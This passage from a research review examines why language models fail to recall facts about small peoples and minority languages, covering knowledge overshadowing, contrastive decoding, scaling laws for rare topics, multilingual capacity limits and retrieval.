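The maps worked consistently once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training text about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Success correlated more strongly with these joint appearances (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66). For a small people, this suggests that passing mentions of its name help less than sentences that connect the name to a fact. The thresholds are averages over relations, and some maps worked below them, so they are not the minimum needed to learn one fact.

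Calderon and colleagues found that in the strongest models, frequency affects recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the popular facts, from the most visited fifth of the study's Wikipedia pages, and 94.5% of the rare ones, from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. That amounts to 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. If it had stored the rare facts as reliably as the popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so the difference in storage accounts for about 3 of the 24 points.

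*Beyond Questions* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on topics of high, middle and low popularity and found that the size of popularity's effect also varied between models.

### When a popular answer overshadows a rare one

Models sometimes fail to recall a rare fact because a more frequent, related fact displaces it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The model had followed the condition "AI scientist" and ignored "female".

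*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits such prompts into parts. Its notation also fits a small people that shares a name with a larger one. For example, West Frisian, spoken in the Netherlands, has several hundred thousand speakers, while North Frisian, spoken in Germany, has several thousand.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X_share | Shared part of the prompt | "In which country do most speakers of … Frisian live?" |
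| x_a | Distinctive part of the popular prompt | "West" |
| Y_a | Popular answer | "The Netherlands" |
| x_b | Distinctive part of the rare prompt | "North" |
| Y_b | Rare answer | "Germany" |

Suppose the training text contains m statements that lead to Y_a and n that lead to Y_b. A model that ignored the distinctive word would do best to answer "the Netherlands" with probability m/(m + n), which is 99% if the ratio is 100 to 1. For the model to answer correctly, the single word "North" must outweigh that expectation. If the word has too little influence, the probabilities after the full question stay close to those after the shared part alone, and the model answers that North Frisian speakers live in the Netherlands.

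For peoples that share a region, X_share might be a question about weddings in Vietnam, x_b the name of the Hmong minority, and Y_a a custom of the Kinh majority. In a similar real case from the 2025 paper, a Qwen model was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning and answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

The researchers measure overshadowing by

R = p(Y_a | X_share, x_b) / p(Y_a | X_share, x_a).

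If the model answers "the Netherlands" to 45% of the questions about North Frisian and 90% of those about West Frisian, R is 0.5. Dividing by the West Frisian rate adjusts for models that have not learned the popular fact well either.

### How the errors grow

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the year or place of an event, and varied the ratio of popular to rare examples. The table shows R as a percentage.

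| Model and type of fact | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, time | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, place | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Pythia-410M, time | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Pythia-410M, place | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |

For the 2025 paper, the researchers also trained models from scratch on random tokens, changing one factor at a time. R rose in proportion to the logarithm of the popularity ratio P = m/n:

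R = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The same kind of formula fitted the relative length

L = [length of X_share + length of x_b] / length of x_b,

with length in tokens. If every word and the question mark in the Frisian example is one token, L is (10 + 1)/1 = 11. An introduction of 40 tokens about Frisian culture in general would raise it to 51 and make the error more likely. The formulas predicted the error rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%. They can hold only within a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate does not.

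In the 2024 experiments, repeating the rare condition in the prompt lowered the error rate for some models and ratios and raised it for others.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, describe the experimental design, which they took from the earlier 2025 paper. In each group of examples, P distinctive parts lead to the same popular answer and one leads to a different answer. This resembles the Slavic family, where many languages have noun cases and Bulgarian has almost none. It is less like the case of Frisian, where a single large language accounts for most of the text, so the measured rates may not apply there.

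### Does overshadowing grow with model size?

Zhang and colleagues conclude in both papers that larger models overshadow rare facts more, but the evidence within a single model family is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, the average rate for the Pythia models was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, between 78.4% and 78.7% at the next three sizes, and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. Llama-2-7B reached 90.3%, but it differs from Pythia in more than size.

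Huang and colleagues measured Pythia models after every pass through the data instead of only at the end. Larger models started giving the popular answer to rare questions earlier, but they also recovered sooner. Once a model had learned the popular statements, the rare ones made up a growing share of its remaining errors, so further training concentrated on them. Theory predicts this order of learning for unbalanced data. With a larger dataset, this error began earlier and recovery was slower, because the model had more rare facts to learn.

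Whether a larger model looks worse can therefore depend on when training stops. The models were also small by current standards. Stronger weight decay, which can make the vectors of rare categories merge, also raised the error rate in the 2024 experiments.

### Recovering the rare answer

If the model has learned the rare fact, a change to how it picks its next word can bring the fact out. Contrastive decoding compares the model's probabilities for the full prompt X with those for a prompt X′ that lacks the overshadowed words. In its simplest form, each candidate answer y gets the score

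log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′).

Suppose the model gives "the Netherlands" a probability of 0.60 and "Germany" 0.30 when asked about North Frisian, and 0.90 and 0.05 when the question omits "North". Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its probability with "North" divided by its probability without it. The Netherlands scores −0.41 and Germany 1.79, so the model now answers "Germany". The program finds the overshadowed words by deleting parts of the prompt one at a time and checking how the probabilities change. It considers only answers with at least 1% of the top answer's probability, since a nonsensical answer could otherwise win through a small rise in a tiny probability.

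In the 2024 experiments, this kind of decoding cut Llama-2-7B's error rate on time questions from 45.7% to 32.3% at a ratio of 10 to 1, and from 70.5% to 52.4% at 100 to 1. In 2025, an improved version, CoDA, raised accuracy on a similar set of questions from 41.4% to 65.0% for Llama-2-7B and from 39.5% to 61.2% for Mistral-7B. Asking these models to reason step by step slightly lowered their scores. Even with CoDA, both models got more than a third of the questions wrong. CoDA also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

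### Poor separation or a lost competition

Deleting the group's name from the question shows whether the name influenced the answer. An unchanged answer could mean that the model never learned anything about North Frisian, or that it learned the right country but still gave the popular answer.

A better test keeps the fact the same and changes the competing answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) first asked questions without answer options, then offered the right answer beside three more famous wrong ones. Five open models chose correctly on only 52% of the 1,529 questions they had answered correctly without options. The models seem to have known these answers but failed to choose them. However, the researchers report no results for less famous wrong options on those questions, so offering any options at all may have caused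 some of the errors. On the full question set, Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones.

The effect was clearer in stronger models. When the wrong options were made more famous, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. Almost all the wrong options in the test were more famous than the right answer, so it means little that nearly all the models' wrong choices were too.

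For a small people, a researcher can combine this test with others that reduce the advantage of the popular answer:

| Test on a question about B | The model separates A and B poorly | The model separates them, but A's answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Replace A's answer among the options with an obscure wrong one | Accuracy stays near chance | Accuracy rises |
| Use contrastive decoding | B's answer stays low | B's answer often comes out on top |
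| Give the original passage as a cue, or time to reason | The model still answers for A or guesses | The model often finds B's answer |
| Fit a linear map for the relation on other groups and apply it to B | It gives A's answer or a random one | It gives B's answer |

The effect of reasoning on Gemini 3 Pro is more consistent with competing answers interfering with recall than with missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that, among facts the model had stored, reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, but a 12.5-point gap between the two remained.

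## Does making models larger fix the problem?

Larger models, meaning those with more parameters, store far more rare facts than small ones. They improve less at recalling those facts, and size seems to change little about which group or language variety they default to. The effect of size is hard to isolate because larger models usually also train on more text, and often on newer text. The clearest evidence comes from families of models that one developer released in several sizes.

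### Storing more features than dimensions

The activations at each layer of a language model form a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, or dimensions, yet the model has to represent far more things than that. In superposition, a network gives each feature, such as a fact or a name, its own direction in this space and lets the directions overlap. Reading out feature i then gives

rᵢ = vᵢ · vᵢ + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ,

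where v is a feature's direction and the sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Two random directions in N dimensions overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger model therefore has less interference, and a fact that occurs more often in training has a stronger signal. On this account, a model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference.

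The 1/√N estimate assumes nearly random directions. Two related peoples share many properties, so their directions probably overlap more than the estimate predicts, and extra dimensions alone might not separate them. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### A law for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues tested this account on scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. A program scored each reference by comparing it with public databases, and a language model scored whether it suited the topic. They multiplied the two scores to get the reference's quality, from 0 to 1.

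For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, quality followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of published works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. The curve explains 60% of the variation (R² = 0.599) across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and adding frequency explains another 18%.

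The curve is almost straight in the middle, so simple arithmetic gives the trade-off there. Quality rises by about 0.224 for every tenfold increase in parameters (measured within the Llama family) and by 0.080 for every tenfold increase in published works (measured across families). A topic with 100 times fewer works therefore scores about 2 × 0.080 = 0.16 lower. Making up that loss takes about five times the parameters, because 0.16/0.224 = 0.71 and 10^0.71 ≈ 5. The coefficients of the full curve give about four times.

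Outside the middle of the fitted curve, how much a larger model helps depends on where a topic starts. The table applies the curve to a topic with a million works and one with 100.

| Parameters | Million works | 100 works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2 trillion | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

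Making a model larger improves its performance on common topics first, so the gap between common and rare topics widens before it narrows. A developer who moves from a small model to a medium-sized one could improve every score and still leave rare topics further behind common ones.

The last two rows go beyond the models used to fit the curve, so its predictions there may be too high. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention, while the curve predicts 0.91 and 0.56. With ten references per topic, the difference could be noise, but Smith and colleagues also found that models of DeepSeek's type generally scored below the curve. They estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The published coefficients, which are rounded, give about 33 trillion.

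The smallest models repeated familiar references when they lacked others, rather than leaving gaps. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used a first author called Smith in all 24 topics. These answers resemble merging, since the model replaces an item it cannot recall with a well-known one. Larger models recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

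The law covers only English references, and its numbers may not carry over to funeral customs or verb forms. Models of the same size also differed by up to 0.23 in quality, so training matters as well as size. Because the models had to produce references from memory, the score reflects both what they had stored and how well they could retrieve it.

An earlier estimate was 20 times the 2026 figure. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. On questions with fewer than 100 documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line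 to a competitive score gave about one quadrillion parameters.

The two estimates concern different tasks, and both extend a curve far beyond the data. Newer models do much better on rare Wikipedia facts than the BLOOM trend predicts, so the older figure is best read as a sign that increasing size alone is an inefficient fix.

Kandpal and colleagues also gave two reasons to think that the shortage of text is the real cause. First, they deleted the documents relevant to some questions and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, and its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that previously had many such documents. Second, people who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions are not harder in themselves.

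Adding more web text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that facts that are rare in one are usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. For a small people, text from outside the usual collections would add more than another crawl of the same web.

### Recall lags behind storage

The strongest models of early 2026 had almost closed the gap in storing facts from Wikipedia, but Calderon and colleagues found that the models often failed to recall stored facts, especially rare ones.

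The Gemma 3 family shows the effect of size more directly, because the researchers tested it in four sizes. From 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that it had stored but could not recall grew to a peak of 40% without reasoning and 33% with it. Some of this growth is expected, since a model can fail to recall only what it has stored. Even so, the larger versions could not recall many of the facts they had gained.

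When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reasoned before answering, the share of facts they could not recall fell from 26–34% to 11–12%. Reasoning also helped when a question reversed the usual order of a fact. For example, models find it easier to say where a band first played than to name the band that first played there. GPT-5's recall was 9 points lower on such reversed questions, and reasoning reduced the gap to 2 points. This matters for small peoples because sources usually name the people first and then describe the custom, while a user may describe the custom and ask whose it is.

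These results seem to conflict with the law for references, which treats rare items as indistinguishable from noise, but the tests give the model different amounts of help. Calderon and colleagues measured storage by supplying the passage that leads up to the fact, whereas a request for ten references supplies only a topic. A weakly stored fact could be enough to complete a familiar passage but not to answer a bare question. Wikipedia's text is also copied across the web more than most other sources on rare subjects, so storage may still be the main problem for subjects outside Wikipedia. On the grammar of obscure languages, even recent models do no better than they would by always giving the same answer.

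### Recalling one account and omitting the other

A question about a group often has more than one right answer, because its members differ. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models recall more than one answer. The team searched web text that a standard quality filter had rejected, looking for documents that disagree about the same fact. After checks by language models, web searches and human reviewers, they kept 1,094 questions. One asks which birth date sources report for Mother Teresa; some give 26 August 1910 and others 27 August.

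A model scores complete recall if it gives every documented account and nothing wrong, and partial recall if it gives only some of them. Any wrong answer counts as a failure. The results for the Qwen3.5 family show what size adds:

| Parameters | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% |
| 9 billion | 12.25% | 46.25% | 41.50% |
| 27 billion | 19.47% | 55.48% | 25.05% |
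| 122 billion | 28.24% | 57.22% | 14.53% |
| 397 billion | 32.27% | 59.23% | 8.50% |

The largest model almost always recalled something, but it gave partial answers more often than the smallest model did. Kimi-K3, the best of the 32 models in the study, gave every account for 52.38% of the questions and failed on 2.38%.

Ordinary tests count partial recall as success. Suppose that two branches of a people bury their dead differently, and most writing describes the first branch. A model that recalls only the first branch's custom passes any test that accepts that custom as an answer, but it also ascribes the custom to the second branch. A score for the whole people would rise as the model grew, despite this flattening.

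The number of documents supporting each account predicted which failure occurred. When the less common account had one standard deviation more documents, complete recall was 15 points higher and partial recall 15 points lower. When the more common account had one standard deviation more, partial recall was 14 points higher and outright failure 10 points lower. More text about the dominant branch would therefore mainly help a model recall the dominant custom, while more text about the other branch would help it recall both. These findings are correlations, because developers do not disclose their training data and Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection instead.

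Reasoning helped the larger models more. It raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 0.7 to 4.4 points for Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In two cases that the researchers describe, the reasoning model settled on one account as the consensus and dropped the other. For 206 questions, no model gave every account.

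The benchmark is only an analogy for groups. News and public information make up 39% of its questions, and some of the disagreements are probably errors in one source, such as a wrong date, which a model can rightly leave out. But when two groups have different customs, an answer that leaves one out omits something true.

### Many languages in one model

Languages that share a model also share its parameters. As a model of fixed size is trained on more languages, its performance on each one gets worse, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, showed this in a very small model (1.49 million parameters) that rewrites informal spellings such as "tmrw". Its average score over ten languages peaked at 0.316 when it was trained on two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve. The fall was steeper when the total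 amount of training text was held fixed as languages were added.

The largest study of the effect, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters in 774 experiments. The researchers fitted this formula for the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, in each language:

L = L∞ + A K^0.11 / N^α + B K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The positive exponent 0.11 means that more languages need more parameters. The negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it benefits from the others.

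A developer needs about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text to train a model on four times as many languages without a higher loss. That is 32% less text per language, and nearly four times the computation (1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84). Making the model larger reduced the extra loss from adding languages more than adding text did.

Languages helped one another most if they were related or shared a script, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. This lowers the loss but does not show that the model keeps the languages separate. A model that predicts Galician from what it has learned of Portuguese will have a lower loss on Galician than a model that has learned neither, but it may still write Portuguese when someone asks for Galician. The formula also assumes equal amounts of text in every language. Small languages have too little text for that, and repeating the same text brings diminishing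 returns.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which stores many alternative blocks of parameters but uses only a few for each token, so it adds storage with little extra computation per token. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, trained 64 such models on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages. With equal text per language, training on 200 languages instead of 12 raised the loss on the same 12 languages by 0.080 with one expert and by 0.014 with 32, a reduction of 83%. Two repetitions at one model size gave reductions of 83% and 66%.

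That result is an average, which can hide declines in individual languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded one model from 50 to 200 languages, 1.92 times the computation returned the average loss on the original 50 to its previous level, but 32 of those 50 languages were still worse off than before. Another configuration, at 2.32 times the computation, left none worse off. A developer who reports only the average could therefore claim that a model had expanded to 200 languages without getting worse at the original 50, even though it had got worse at most of them.

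In theory, telling many languages apart takes very little room. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, proved that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Their construction joins a vector z for the concept to a vector u for the language:

x = (z, u) / √(1 + r²),

where r is the length of u. "Dog" and *Hund* share z and differ in u. The number of language vectors that fit a fixed angle apart grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. The Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters already has 1,152.

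The proof is less reassuring for groups than it sounds, because it requires every language to have the same concepts, with the same pattern of similarity among them. The paper suggests that English could serve as the reference. A model that met this condition would relate the Igbo word for family to neighbouring concepts exactly as it relates the English word. It would keep the languages separate but merge concepts that their speakers understand differently. The paper acknowledges that concepts specific to one language may need further dimensions, but leaves these to later work.

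Its experiments also suggest that data is the practical constraint. Small models trained on up to 100 languages got worse in four of eight set-ups, generally those where the tested languages had less training text.

### Sibling groups and default answers

The evidence above concerns single facts or whole languages. Few studies test sibling groups across model sizes. The clearest is Oh and colleagues' test of national varieties of English, in which the smallest model had 0.6 billion parameters. Models had to name the variety and choose a suitable reply. Performance on both tasks improved steadily with size, then levelled off among the largest models. The levelling off is uncertain because it depends partly on unofficial estimates of the Claude models' sizes.

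Larger models still favoured American and British English. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 5 points below a rule that always answers "British". GPT-OSS-120B recognised Canadian English 31% of the time and labelled it American 27% of the time. Qwen3-235B, which is about twice as large, leaned far more heavily towards "American". The difference between these two models evidently came more from training than from size.

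Making a model larger may not help at all with a language that has little text. *ADAGE* (2026) tested reasoning about proverbs in several languages. On Arabic proverbs, Gemma 3 rose from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1% at 27 billion. Qwen 3 gained 20.8 points between 1.7 and 8 billion, but only 1.9 more by 32 billion. On Amharic proverbs, models of every size scored between 24% and 41%, close to chance. *ADAGE* concludes that the models are limited by their competence in Amharic rather than their ability to reason. The Amharic result covers only one language and does not test siblings, but many small languages have far less text than Amharic.

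There is even less evidence on default output, and most of it suggests that size makes little difference. After post-training, four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters all adapted very little to users who wrote with British spelling. Larger models may even flatten differences more. In Li and colleagues' simulated survey, Llama 3.1 405B gave near-unanimous answers on abortion in far more subgroups than the 8-billion-parameter version. In larger Pythia models, popular facts also began to overshadow rare ones earlier in training, though these models recovered sooner.

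A plausible reason is that a larger model can store more dialect, but nearly all the preferred replies in its post-training are still in the standard variety. A proper test would use one family of models, trained on the same text in several sizes, and measure identification, paired questions, default output and requested output on the same sibling groups. If requested output improved with size while default output stayed the same, post-training would be at fault.

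### Looking it up instead

Retrieval is an alternative to making models larger. Here the word means searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches to the prompt, rather than recalling facts from the model's own parameters. The model can then read a fact that it never stored or cannot recall. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the search succeeds, a model depends much less on having seen many relevant documents in training, though the search itself worked somewhat less well for facts with few documents. Smith and colleagues likewise recommend retrieval for topics too rare to recall, where the alternative is a model about 30 times larger than any they tested. GPT-5.5 and AutoTypologist also did better on grammar with reference material than from memory.

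Retrieval can also reintroduce merging during the search. A search for North Frisian weddings may return pages about West Frisian ones, and a collection sorted by a language identifier contains that program's errors. Because more documents support the common account of a custom, a search that returns only the top few will tend to miss the less common one. Researchers could test the search program as they test a model, by running the same query for each sibling group and making a confusion matrix of the documents it returns. Asking it for documents that disagree would help reveal variation within a group.

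Giving a model a document about a people does not change the language or dialect it replies in. Giving it example exchanges might, since five were enough to make Command R+ write more dialect. A program could search for examples in the user's own language or dialect. For the dialect of Mainz, it could look up each word in the dictionary that the researchers used for their test. Calderon and colleagues caution that models still need knowledge of their own for speed and fluency, and to connect facts in different contexts. Retrieval also requires that somebody has written the document. For many small peoples, linguists, ethnographers or the communities themselves would first have to record the information.
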